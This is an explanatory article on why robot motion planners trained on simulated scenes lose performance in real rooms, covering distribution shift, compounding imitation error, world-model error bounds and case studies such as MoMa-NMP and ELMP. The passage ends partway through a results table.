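# Learned robot planners trained in simulation: why they fail in real conditions, and how online adaptation helps

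## Learned planners, synthetic training data and distribution shift

A robot planner is software that works out how a robot gets from its current state to a goal. It takes a description of the surroundings and returns a path for an arm, a route for a vehicle, or an ordered list of actions such as opening a drawer and taking out a cup. For decades engineers wrote planners by hand, as search or optimisation procedures, but many planners now contain neural networks. In a *learned planner*, a trained model produces the path, samples, predictions or scores that determine what the robot does next.

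A learned planner usually trains on states, scenes and tasks generated by a program. The robot then works in kitchens, warehouses and streets, where the furniture, cameras, friction and requests all differ, and its success rate is often lower than in simulation. The general term for the cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between how probable situations are in training and how probable they are in use. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, attributes the problem to an assumption behind most machine learning, that training data and test data come from the same distribution. The narrower term *reality gap* refers to the differences between a simulator and the real world that change how a robot performs.

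Engineers can try to deal with the mismatch before the robot leaves the laboratory. They can also leave some of the learning for *deployment*, when the robot does its real work. *Online adaptation* means changing a planner during deployment, using what the robot has just observed. It can recover much of the lost performance but can also damage a planner that worked.

### What a planner computes and where learning enters

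Seven joint angles completely determine the pose of a seven-joint robot arm, so engineers treat each pose as a point in a seven-dimensional *configuration space*, where every obstacle becomes a forbidden region. In *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*, Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) define path planning as finding a path from a given start to a given goal that never leaves the free part of this space.

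The forbidden regions have no simple formula, so a planner has to test individual poses for collision. These tests can take up to 90% of its computing time. Sampling-based planners draw random poses, keep the collision-free ones and join them into a tree or a road map until a path connects the start to the goal. Optimisation-based planners start with a rough path and adjust it until its score, which may penalise collisions, length and jerkiness, stops improving.

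A neural network can do all of the planning, taking the scene, start and goal as input and producing a motion, or it can do only part of it. In a planner called PDMP, a network learns where in the space to sample. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues list PDMP at 6.0 seconds per problem and 96% success, compared with 13.8 seconds and 43% for the classical algorithm RRT*. In DJ-GOMP, the network only supplies an optimiser's initial guess, and planning takes 0.75 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds for the optimiser TrajOpt.

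Other networks predict outcomes. A learned collision checker estimates whether a pose touches anything. A *world model* predicts the result of each candidate sequence of actions, and the planner picks the sequence with the best predicted result. The remaining use of learning is scoring, which matters most in task and motion planning, where the planner combines symbolic steps (pick up the block, put it on the tray) with the geometry of carrying them out. *REAP* (2026) describes earlier systems of this type that use a graph neural network to guide the search among plans and other networks to predict from images whether an action is feasible. Diffusion models, which generate samples by removing noise in stages, can supply the continuous values these plans need.

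The effect of a bad output depends on the network's role in planning. If the network only suggests samples and an exact geometric checker approves the final path, a poor suggestion wastes time, but the final path is still collision-free on the robot's map. A network that outputs the motion directly has no such check. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, draw the same contrast for robots among moving obstacles. They describe direct policies as fast and compact, but with limited generalisation and weak safety guarantees. They describe classical planners with learned components as interpretable, but dependent on how well those components generalise.

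### Why the training data are synthetic

Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but no comparable archive of robot motion exists. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues report that almost every planning network has trained on a limited dataset gathered for its own problem. Collecting data on real robots is slow, and the hardware costs money. Somebody also has to reset the scene, and an untrained policy can break the robot or hurt a bystander. Current simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026). In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) gives the example of the robotics company Figure, which said it had gathered years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours and that the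 resulting model walked on a real robot without changes.

Labels also take little effort to produce. A simulator holds the exact position of every object, so a program can check any pose for collision. A slow classical planner can solve each problem offline, and the network then learns to reproduce its answers in a fraction of the time. These answers usually come from planners in the Open Motion Planning Library or from cuRobo, a trajectory optimiser that runs on graphics processors.

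A typical generator places furniture of random dimensions around the robot and scatters objects on the surfaces. It samples a start pose and a goal pose, discards impossible pairs, then calls the classical planner and stores the problem with its solution. Generators for household tasks also sample an instruction, with its objects and target places. Every range and probability in the program is a choice, deliberate or not, and together these choices define the training distribution.

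### Four mismatches

Training *scenes and tasks* differ from real ones when the generator produces them with the wrong frequencies or leaves some out. MotionBenchMaker, a tool that assembles scenes from a library of parts, tends to produce one large piece of furniture with a few small, widely spaced items around it. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues report that planners trained on such scenes struggle in real, cluttered settings. These differences matter because motion planning is discontinuous. Lowering a shelf board by two centimetres barely changes a photograph of the room but may close the arm's only passage, so a network that interpolates between familiar scenes can make large errors.

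*Sensor observations* in simulation differ from real ones even when the simulated scene is accurate. A simulated depth camera computes distances from the scene's geometry and returns a nearly perfect image, while a real one leaves holes at the edges of objects, loses accuracy with distance and is affected by ambient light. Many simulators approximate these errors with Gaussian noise of fixed size, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that real noise varies with the surface, the temperature and the robot's motion, and is correlated over time. A planner trained on clean images may mistake a hole in a real depth image for free space.

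*Dynamics* differ when the same action has different effects. Lee notes that walking transfers well but hammering a nail does not. The floor stays still as the robot walks, whereas simulating a hammer requires a good model of every force and friction between tool and hand. If that model is slightly wrong, the robot can learn a grip that works only in simulation. Batteries also matter because their voltage drops under load, which lowers the torque a motor can deliver, and few simulators include them.

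Even in a world identical to the simulator, a planner's own actions can lead the robot into states absent from its training data as small execution errors add up. This is called *state drift*. For example, driving demonstrations mostly show a car near the middle of its lane. After a few slight steering errors, a learned driver can end up near the kerb, where the demonstrations include few examples of how to get back.

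Aljalbout and colleagues define three gaps between simulation and reality. The dynamics gap is the divergence between the simulator's distribution of next states and the real one, averaged over the states and actions that occur in reality. The perception gap is the same measure for sensor readings. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality, where a *policy* is any rule that maps what the robot knows to what it does. A large dynamics gap need not produce a large performance gap, since the policy may be insensitive to what the simulator gets wrong. Performance can also fall when the dynamics and perception gaps are both zero, if the robot meets a different mix of problems in reality than it did in simulation.

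### The same planner, two mixes of problems

Let x stand for one planning problem, f for the planner, and ℓ(f, x) for its loss on that problem, which is 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The generator draws problems with probability p(x), and real work draws them with probability q(x). The two expected losses are

training loss = Σ p(x) ℓ(f, x)

deployment loss = Σ q(x) ℓ(f, x).

The two lines contain the same individual losses but weight them differently. Training reduces the first sum, but the robot's performance in real conditions depends on the second.

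Now suppose that the simulator is perfect, in its physics and in its sensors, and that the planner meets only two kinds of problem.

| | Success rate | Share in training | Share in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching across a table | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| Reaching into a shelf | 50% | 10% | 60% |

In training, the planner succeeds on 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of problems. In use, it succeeds on 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%. Its success rate on each type of problem is unchanged, so the drop of 22.5 percentage points comes entirely from the different mix of problems. Better friction models or sharper rendering would not recover any of it.

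*Importance weighting* corrects the arithmetic. It multiplies each training example by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its real frequency to its training frequency:

deployment loss = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(f, x).

A table problem gets the weight 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and a shelf problem gets 0.6/0.1, or 6. The weighted average over the training set is 68%, which is the correct forecast, obtained without any real trials. The same weights can go into the training objective, so that a failure on a shelf problem counts 13.5 times as much as one on a table problem.

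Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 generated problems with these weights give an estimate about as precise as 265 problems drawn from real use. The method works only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. If a tenth of the real jobs involve drawers and the generator never made a drawer, the ratio divides by zero, and no weighting of tables and shelves will show how the planner does on drawers. The method also requires knowing q, which can only be guessed before the robot starts work.

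### Errors that compound

The table-and-shelf example treats each problem as a single event that goes well or badly, but carrying out a plan takes many steps, and each step affects the next. Suppose that a policy has a 1% chance of error at every step, independently, and that the robot never recovers from an error. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. If every step from the first error onward counts as lost, a 100-step run loses about 37 steps on average, and a 200-step run loses about 114, roughly three times as many.

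*Behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, faces exactly this problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound in earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the learner's error rate on states that the expert visits. Then

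total cost of learner ≤ total cost of expert + T²ε.

The extra term has two factors of T because an error can occur at any of T steps, and each error can affect up to T later steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra term is 100, the largest cost a run can have, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. In some problems the cost does grow with the square of the run's length, so the bound is not merely pessimistic.

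The remedy in the same paper is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy, if need be with the expert taking control part of the time, and log every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

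After enough rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation. Its guarantee is linear in the length of the run:

total cost of learner ≤ total cost of expert + uTε + a constant.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 3, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the middle term is 3.

The bound depends heavily on its conditions. The expert has to label whatever states the learner reaches, including odd ones. Recovery has to be possible, because if one slip ruins the rest of the task, u is itself of the order of T and the bound is quadratic again. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, and the proof assumes a well-behaved (strongly convex) loss and, in its simplest form, unlimited samples in every round. Also, ε is now the error of the best single policy over all the states that the successive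 learners visited, which are often harder than the expert's own. Labelling is easy in simulation, because a classical planner can label any state given some computing time. Researchers have since fine-tuned arm planners on this kind of *on-policy data*, collected by running the planner being trained. On a real robot, the labels have to come from a person or from a planner with an accurate map.

Researchers still disagree about how badly plain cloning performs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of the quadratic penalty came from the earlier analysis and the choice of loss. They use one set of parameters for all time steps and train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to what the expert did. If the expert is deterministic and the policy class can represent it, the learner's shortfall against the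 expert then grows only linearly with the length of the run, for a fixed number of demonstrations. This is because their limit on the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run does not depend on the run's length, and a departure can add no more than that length to the shortfall. Under these assumptions, interactive methods such as DAgger have no general advantage. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to make runs of different lengths comparable, the shortfall did not grow with run length.

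That argument requires the learner to match the expert exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for chess moves or words but not for joint angles, which are real numbers that a network never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a much more pessimistic result for this setting. It constructs systems that are stable, meaning that the effects of disturbances die away exponentially, and whose experts are smooth and deterministic. Any smooth, deterministic learner that sees only demonstrations can still have an execution error that exceeds its error on the demonstration data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations, each with an expert whose policy would destabilise the other system. A learner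 that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no command eventually outperformed every learned policy tested.

The two results are compatible, and neither describes an average robot. The exponential bound is a worst case. Demonstrations that cover the state space widely enough avoid exponential error growth, and so can more complex policies, such as diffusion models or those that use *action chunking*, in which a model predicts several actions at once and executes them before taking a new observation. In unstable systems, this growth cannot be avoided without interaction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) accepts the lower bound and studies two interventions, action chunking and broader data.

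Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, observe that nearly every large robot policy of recent years uses action chunking. Chunking is commonly thought to help because the policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to err. They tested this explanation on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, with 50 human demonstrations each, by making policies choose a fresh action at every step from an observation several steps old. These delayed policies did as well as chunking or better, without reducing the number of decisions. They also found that acting on older observations reduces compounding error, and that a chunked model gains further from behaving like an ensemble of policies with different delays. Behavioral cloning can therefore do better than the 2010 bound suggests, but this depends on particular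 choices of data and policy.

### Errors in a model of the world

A planner with a world model can also choose badly because the model's predictions are wrong, even if its search is flawless. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the error in a policy's estimated value in terms of the model's error. A policy's value is the expected sum of its future rewards, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before.

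Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the classical version as follows. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's reward is wrong by at most ρ, and its distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most ε, summing the absolute differences in probability. Then

value error ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. Reward errors contribute to the bound in proportion to this horizon, and dynamics errors in proportion to its square. With γ = 0.99, a perfect reward model and ε = 0.02, the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The bound is then 99 and the largest possible value is 100, so a 1% error per step again leaves a bound that guarantees almost nothing.

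Part of this is slack in the proof, which lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step until it has misplaced more than there is. Lobel and Parr track how much of the true and the predicted distributions still overlaps. After t steps at least (1 − ε/2) to the power t remains, and this gives

value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

For the same numbers, the bound is about 50. No general bound can be smaller, because a two-state example reaches it exactly. The estimated value of a policy can therefore be off by half the maximum possible return, even when the model is 99% accurate at each step.

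Planning adds a further loss, because the planner picks whichever option looks best in the faulty model. The model may overestimate the policy it ranks first and underestimate the truly best one, so the lost performance can be twice the value error. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which concerns machine-learning agents and not robots, gives a bound for runs of fixed length H with a final score between 0 and 1. The error is at most the error in judging the outcome plus H times the per-step model error, with that product capped at 1. If the best candidate beats the runner-up by more than twice this total, the planner still chooses correctly. At 1% per step, the model contributes 0.1 over ten steps and the full 1 over a hundred, which is one reason to plan a short way ahead and then observe again. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the practice of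 keeping simulated runs under about ten steps to the quadratic growth of the error.

The lemma assumes a limit on the model's error in every state and for every policy. But a real model is accurate only where it had training data, and a strong search may choose plans because the model wrongly predicts good outcomes for them. A second version of the lemma in the same survey accounts for this by adding a term for the distance between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data. Improving a planner therefore tends to make its world model less accurate in the states the planner now visits, unless the model is also trained on data from the new behaviour.

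### Widen, fit or adapt

*Domain randomization* widens the simulated distribution by varying friction, mass, lighting, textures, sensor noise and delays over broad ranges, in the hope that real conditions fall within them. This gives p(x) some weight wherever q(x) might have any. Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to some of the best-known successes of simulation training, including four-legged walking and drone racing at the level of human champions. The ranges need not stay fixed. One scheme widens them as the policy succeeds in easier settings, and another sets them from real recordings. However, randomization can only vary what the simulator models. If every simulated link is perfectly rigid, no choice of parameters will produce one that bends. Some of the training also covers conditions the robot will never encounter.

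*System identification* instead fits the simulator to one real machine. The engineer records a real run, replays the same commands in simulation, and adjusts parameters such as mass, friction and delay until the two sequences of states match as closely as possible. The offline replay error, which is the mean squared difference between the sequences, measures the remaining mismatch. When the runs still disagree because the simulator's equations are wrong, a neural network can learn the difference. One group did this for fast quadrotors by adding learned forces and torques to a standard aerodynamic model. A better fit narrows the dynamics gap but doesn't correct for a scene generator that produced too few shelves.

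Neither method is reliable without checking the results on a real robot. One such check is the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which measures how well the scores of several policies in simulation correlate with their scores on the robot. A coefficient near 1 means that improvement in simulation predicts improvement on the robot. If it is near 0, developers are optimizing a score that has little to do with real performance, even if the policies happen to work well. The general recipe of Aljalbout and colleagues therefore ends with a loop in which the team measures real performance, adjusts the simulator and trains again.

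Adaptation after deployment lets the robot make some of the corrections itself. Some methods leave every weight unchanged. For example, a run-time monitor can hand control to a person where failure looks likely. Paudel describes a driving system that recorded its pedestrian detector's performance at each location and withheld autonomy where the record was poor. Other systems choose among several fixed models based on which has been working. Rapid motor adaptation trains an encoder in simulation, where the true physical parameters are available, to infer a compact description of the current dynamics, and the policy adjusts its actions to that description. Other methods keep training the world model or the planner during deployment. Only these methods can teach the robot about drawers if the generator had none, because new data extend the training distribution to the conditions where the robot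 works, but they also expose the planner to failures that a frozen one cannot have.

### Forgetting, replay and drift

*Continual learning* is training on data that arrive in sequence while trying to keep what was learned earlier. Its best-known hazard is *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. A network stores all its skills in the same weights, so an update that improves one skill may worsen another. Suppose the planner from the table-and-shelf example spends a month adapting to shelves alone. Its success rate on shelves rises from 50% to 85%, but its success rate on tables falls from 95% to 60%. On the 40/60 mix, its overall success rate rises from 68% to 75%, which looks like progress. At a site with the old 90/10 mix, however, its success rate would be 62.5%, compared with 90.5% before adapting.

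*Replay* mixes stored old examples into training on new ones, so that an update that harms old skills raises the loss. Related methods use the stored examples as a constraint. Gradient episodic memory, for example, alters an update that would raise the loss on them. Replay is easier for a planner trained in simulation, because its generator can produce table problems again on demand. Examples from the robot's own past work need storage and some rule for what to keep. They are also biased, because the robot's behaviour determines which data it collects, and learning from that data can create a feedback loop.

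Drift has several meanings in this literature, and they need different fixes. *State drift*, such as the driver easing towards the kerb, happens within a single run and can occur even when the planner's weights are frozen. More frequent replanning, or training data that show recoveries, can help. *Model drift* is a gradual change in a model's parameters or internal representation during adaptation, so that its parts stop fitting together. If an encoder keeps learning while the module that reads its output stays fixed, the encoder gradually produces a different code for the same scene, which the fixed module then processes incorrectly. The obvious defences are to freeze one part or train the parts jointly.

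*Environment drift* is change over time in the conditions or tasks the robot faces. Gears wear, motors heat up, batteries age, and the owner buys new shelves. Even a planner that fitted its surroundings perfectly on the first day will fit them less well as they change, and adaptation can correct this. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues note that adding just one obstacle or robot to a workspace often means retraining a neural collision checker from scratch. They cite SE3NN as an attempt to avoid this by continually sampling and training on poses near the boundary between free and blocked space, where a checker is most likely to be wrong.

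## Motion planners for robot arms trained on generated scenes

If a planner trains on enough generated scenes, a new obstacle may require no retraining, because most real arrangements will resemble something in the training data. *Neural MP* (Dalal, Khaky and colleagues, 2024) took this approach with an arm fixed to a table. Its program built a million scenes from six types of furniture and appliance, including shelves, cabinets and microwaves, with random dimensions, and filled them with everyday objects from Objaverse, a large collection of 3D models. When an object overlaps another, the program pushes it away until it fits, so it can pack a table tightly. A simpler generator redraws the overlapping object, which favours sparse scenes because crowded ones are rarely free of overlaps.

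AIT*, a sampling-based planner, solved problems in these scenes, and a network learned to imitate the solutions. The network received each scene as a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points on the surfaces around the robot. The network's success rate in held-out simulated scenes was 15% after training on 1,000 solutions, 50% after 10,000, 65% after 100,000 and 80% after a million.

On a real arm with an empty hand, the network alone solved 32 of 48 problems. AIT* solved 35, with 80 seconds of planning per problem. Dalal and colleagues then added *test-time optimization*. The network outputs a probability distribution over motions, so repeated sampling gives different paths. The system samples 100 complete paths, counts how many observed scene points the robot's body would touch along each one, and executes the path with the lowest count. This takes about three seconds and raised the number of problems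 solved to 46.

This procedure does not change the network's weights, so the planner learns nothing from it. It can only choose among paths the network proposes. It also cannot count obstacles the cameras miss, though four cameras at the corners of the table kept this problem small.

The choice of training objects also mattered. In 16 further problems, the arm held an object such as a book or a toy sword. The full system solved 13, but a version trained without the Objaverse models solved only 7. The samples are small, but they suggest that training on furniture made of boxes prepares a planner poorly for the irregular shapes in a real room. Dalal and colleagues list tight spaces and poor point clouds as remaining weaknesses, and both become more serious when the robot works beyond a tabletop.

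### Generating a training set for whole rooms

*MoMa-NMP* (Kan, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) extends the approach to a robot that drives around a room. The robot has a wheeled base that can move in any direction, a seven-joint arm, a depth camera and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances all around the robot). The planner takes a target pose for the hand and outputs five steps of motion at a time. Each step has ten numbers: two for the base's position, one for its heading and seven for the arm's joints.

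Good training examples are hard to produce at this scale, because classical planners also struggle with whole rooms. The pipeline therefore divides the work:

1. A program generates a room with one to seven tables, in a line or a circle. The tables hold shelves, drawers, microwaves and other furniture with compartments. Each table has a one in three chance of a pillar beside it. The program proposes a start pose inside a compartment 95% of the time and a goal pose inside one 75% of the time, then discards the impossible pairs.
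2. The trajectory optimiser cuRobo looks for a route. It often finds none under realistic limits, so the pipeline shrinks its safety margin to 4 millimetres and lets the base move at six times its real top speed.
3. The resulting routes pass too close to obstacles and too fast. A reactive controller called Geometric Fabrics corrects them. It computes accelerations that pull the robot towards a target and push it away from nearby surfaces. Starting from each point on the route, it follows the next five poses and adds clearance.
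4. The pipeline stores the corrected five-step motions as the targets for imitation.

Neither classical component could produce this dataset alone. Geometric Fabrics does no search, so it gets stuck when the robot must first move away from the goal to reach it, and it solved only 17.2% of the test problems by itself. When it follows a route that cuRobo has already found, it only has to keep the robot clear of obstacles.

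The final dataset has about 6.7 million trajectories. The pipeline produced roughly 465 trajectories per hour on one graphics processor, so generating the whole set would take about 14,300 processor-hours. Behaviour cloning reached 48.5% success in simulation when trained on 1.9 million trajectories and 64.8% when trained on the full set.

Kan and colleagues also trained a network on the uncorrected cuRobo motions. It succeeded in only 47.0% of scenes, though it reached the goal region in 99.7% if collisions are ignored. It had learned the routes but not how to stay clear of the furniture, because a network that copies a path 4 millimetres from a shelf has almost no room for error. The two versions also differed in the timing of their targets and in how they handled collisions in the data, so the 18-point difference reflects the whole correction step, not clearance alone.

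### Correcting the states the planner visits

The cloned planner collided in 34.1% of the simulated problems. To counter the compounding error described earlier, Kan and colleagues add a second stage of training on states that the planner itself reaches.

The training starts with two copies of the cloned network, a student that continues to learn and a copy that stays frozen. At each state, the frozen copy proposes five steps of motion from the partial sensor view. Geometric Fabrics, which has the exact position of every obstacle, adjusts the proposal step by step. The student receives the same partial view and trains to output the adjusted motion. If the adjusted motion still hits something, the colliding step and everything after it are discarded.

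The frozen network and the controller together act as a teacher, which drives the simulated robots for the first ten episodes. Control shifts to the student over the next ten, and from then on the student's own mistakes determine which states appear in training. The procedure is related to DAgger, but it discards each batch of states after one use and doesn't need a full planner to produce labels. The published model was trained with 13,800 updates across 16,384 simulated robots, or up to 226 million corrected proposals. A classical planner that needs half a second per problem would be far too slow to label that many.

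Success rose from 64.8% to 87.0%, and collisions fell from 34.1% to 12.3%. The gain was larger where paths are longer and tighter:

| Simulated problems | After cloning | After on-policy correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.8% | 87.0% |
| From one compartment to another | 56.6% | 84.4% |
| Rooms with one table | 73.2% | 90.3% |
| Rooms with seven tables | 57.3% | 84.2% |

The cloned planner's success rate falls by 16 percentage points when the number of tables rises from one to seven, while the corrected planner's falls by 6. Compounding error would produce this pattern. Extra training time is unlikely to explain the difference, because the cloned planner's success rate rose only from 63.8% after about 240,000 updates to 64.8% after 360,000.

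The teacher succeeds on 92.5% of problems, so the student comes within six percentage points of it without access to the exact map. This stage would be impractical on a real robot because it requires knowing the position of every obstacle and colliding many times without damage.

### Training on what the sensors can see

A camera records only the surfaces that face it. If a planner trains on complete point clouds, an area with no points is always free space, so the planner can learn to steer the arm into it. In a real camera view, an area with no points may be the unseen back half of a cabinet.

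MoMa-NMP therefore trains on rendered views. The simulator keeps only the nearest point in each camera pixel and each angular section of the LiDAR scan, so that near objects hide those behind them. It also adds a few millimetres of random noise. To measure the effect, Kan and colleagues trained a second planner on complete point clouds and ran both on the real robot with the same sensors, in 11 tasks across six scenes. The planner trained on rendered views succeeded in 35 of 44 trials (79.5%), and the second planner in 24 (54.5%). The second planner often drove into the hidden parts of mostly visible obstacles.

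If the trials were independent, a 95% interval for the 25-point difference would run from about 6 to 44 points. Repeated trials of the same task are not fully independent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is credible because the collisions happened where they would be expected if the explanation were correct. The rendering is fairly crude. It uses simple noise and does not reproduce the holes and false points of a real depth camera, so most of the benefit probably came from occlusion.

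### Unfamiliar rooms

The main real-world test used 20 tasks in 10 rooms not used in training, with four trials per task. MoMa-NMP succeeded in 62 of 80 trials, or 77.5%. All 18 failures were collisions, some with small obstacles that neither sensor could detect and others with chairs.

The generator made tables, pillars and furniture with compartments, but no chairs. As with the missing drawers in the earlier example, reweighting the existing data could not have revealed or fixed the problem. Chairs could be added to the generator, but the next set of rooms may contain other objects it doesn't make, such as bicycles or ironing boards.

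Sensors and physics cannot explain the whole drop in success from 87.0% in simulation to 77.5% in real rooms. Kan and colleagues also tested the planner on 891 simulated problems from the benchmark for M²Diffuser, another planner, which uses scenes from a different source. MoMa-NMP solved 76.0% of them without retraining, even though that benchmark accepts a hand position within 4 centimetres of the goal and their own requires 1 centimetre. New scenes alone, with simulated sensors, lowered its success about as much as moving to real rooms did. The comparison is only approximate because the M²Diffuser benchmark also counts collisions between parts of the robot.

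### Why the classical planners did so badly

Kan and colleagues compared their planner with cuRobo and with RRTConnect, which grows random trees of poses from the start and the goal until the trees meet.

| | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| MoMa-NMP | 87.0% | 77.5% |
| RRTConnect | 85.3% | 21.3% |
| cuRobo | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The classical planners had large advantages in simulation. They received the exact geometry of the room, eight ready-made poses that reach the goal, and relaxed speed limits for the base. RRTConnect also had up to 60 seconds per problem. On the real robot, the classical planners had to build a map from the first sensor view and plan once from it, with a single target pose for the hand. MoMa-NMP used partial views in both settings and replanned 12 times a second.

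In another simulated experiment, Kan and colleagues isolated the effect of the map by replacing the exact geometry with 5-centimetre blocks built from one partial view. The success rate of cuRobo fell from 36.2% to 6.5%, and that of RRTConnect from 54.1% to 8.6%. Collisions account for only a small part of these failures, so in most cases the planners apparently returned no usable path. Blocks of that size can close a narrow opening or cover the arm's starting position. A partial map therefore harms a classical planner by leaving out hidden obstacles, and can also harm it by filling in free space.

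The comparison is reasonable as a test of complete systems on this robot. Kan and colleagues tried replanning with the classical methods, but it increased collisions. The software has to delete points close to the robot to avoid treating the robot's body as an obstacle, which removes points on nearby furniture too. RRTConnect also often needed more than 30 seconds per plan.

The comparison does not show that learned planning is better than search when both have a good map. With exact geometry, RRTConnect was within two points of MoMa-NMP. cuRobo solved 38 of 48 real problems in Dalal and colleagues' tabletop tests, where four cameras covered the scene and the team tuned the map's resolution for each task. A harder test for MoMa-NMP would be to compare it with a classical planner that merges every new view into one lasting map as the robot drives.

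The two approaches also fail differently. With an exact map, neither cuRobo nor RRTConnect hit anything in simulation, and they failed only when they found no path. MoMa-NMP's failures were almost all collisions. In a home, a robot that stops is usually better than one that hits a cabinet, but both failures count equally in a success rate.

The real trials may also have been easier than the simulated ones, since both classical planners did better in the real rooms than in simulation with a map from one partial view. If so, the 9.5-point drop understates how much performance MoMa-NMP loses by moving from simulation to real rooms.

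### Fine-tuning without an expert

Adding chairs to MoMa-NMP's generator would mean running the compute-heavy pipeline again. *ELMP* (Li, Portela and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to adapt an arm planner to new surroundings with less computation. The planner first learns by behaviour cloning from about 600,000 AIT* solutions in tabletop, cubby and dresser scenes. Fine-tuning then needs new problems but no solutions to them.

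For each new problem, the network plans a complete motion of 69 steps, and a loss function scores it:

loss = w₁ · (distance from target) + w₂ · (collision) + w₃ · (roughness).

The collision term treats the robot and its tool as a set of spheres. If x is the centre of one sphere at one step, and Φ(x) is its distance to the nearest obstacle, negative inside the obstacle, then that sphere adds

max(0, 3 cm − Φ(x)).

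A sphere whose centre is 5 centimetres from the nearest obstacle adds nothing to the sum, and one whose centre is 1 centimetre away adds 2 centimetres. The sum covers all spheres and all steps.

Each new pose is the previous pose plus the network's output, and the distance to a box or cylinder has an exact formula, so the whole calculation is differentiable. The training program can compute how a small change in any weight would alter the total loss, including how an output early in the motion contributes to a collision forty steps later. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. This replaces imitation with direct optimization of the planner's objectives, on paths it produces itself.

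Li and colleagues tested the method in two new simulated environments, a cabinet and a bin. Fine-tuning raised the planner's success rate from 57.3% to 89.8%. A planner trained on AIT* solutions to the same problems reached 85.0%. Generating 200,000 problems took 4.5 processor-hours, while solving them with AIT* would have taken about 1,194. In the original environments, a planner trained on only 10,000 expert solutions and then fine-tuned reached 72.0%, compared with 57.9% for one trained to imitate all 600,000.

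The fine-tuning takes place in a simulator before the robot starts work, so it is not online adaptation as defined earlier. It also requires the exact shape of every obstacle, so an engineer who wants to adapt the planner to a particular kitchen first has to model that kitchen.

On a real arm, the planner succeeded in 26 of 36 trials (72.2%). It did best among clutter on a table (83.3%) and worst at a shelf (58.3%). The collision rate rose from 8.9% in simulation to 25.0% on the real arm. The success rates are harder to compare because the simulated tests required the hand to stop within 1 centimetre of the target, while the successful real runs missed it by 1.94 centimetres on average. The real criterion must have been looser, so performance probably fell by more than the difference between the two success rates.

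Li and colleagues attribute most of the extra collisions to the single depth camera. The arm blocked its view, and its errors near object edges created obstacles that did not exist. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is plausible because ELMP fine-tunes on clean shapes, and MoMa-NMP's experiment found that training on complete views greatly reduced performance.

### Whether generated scenes need to be realistic

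According to the 2026 survey by Soleymanzadeh and colleagues, simulated workspaces lack variety and realism, which is a major obstacle to general-purpose arm planners. Neural MP produces scenes that are more cluttered than those from earlier tools, but it places objects at random, and the survey notes that the results may not resemble real rooms. Generative models can create 3D objects from text or images, but they still perform poorly on objects with moving parts, such as cabinets with doors. The survey recommends combining procedural generation with generative AI.

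Its first author had already tried that combination in *PerFACT* (Soleymanzadeh, Liang and Zheng, 2025), which kept the procedural furniture but used GPT-4 to choose which objects belong on each table and where to place them. A program then moved any objects that still overlapped. Compared with random placement, the share of scenes with overlapping objects fell from 53% to 14%, and the mix of object types became more varied. However, the scenes were less crowded as measured by table coverage, which fell from 20.3% to 14.6%.

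To find out whether this helps a planner, they trained the same network on about 430,000 trajectories from each kind of scene.

| Simulated test | Random placement | Placement by language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 45% | 48% |
| Box | 55% | 59% |
| Bins | 71% | 77% |
| Shelf 1 | 33% | 34% |
| Shelf 2 | 26% | 29% |
| Shelf 3 | 32% | 37% |

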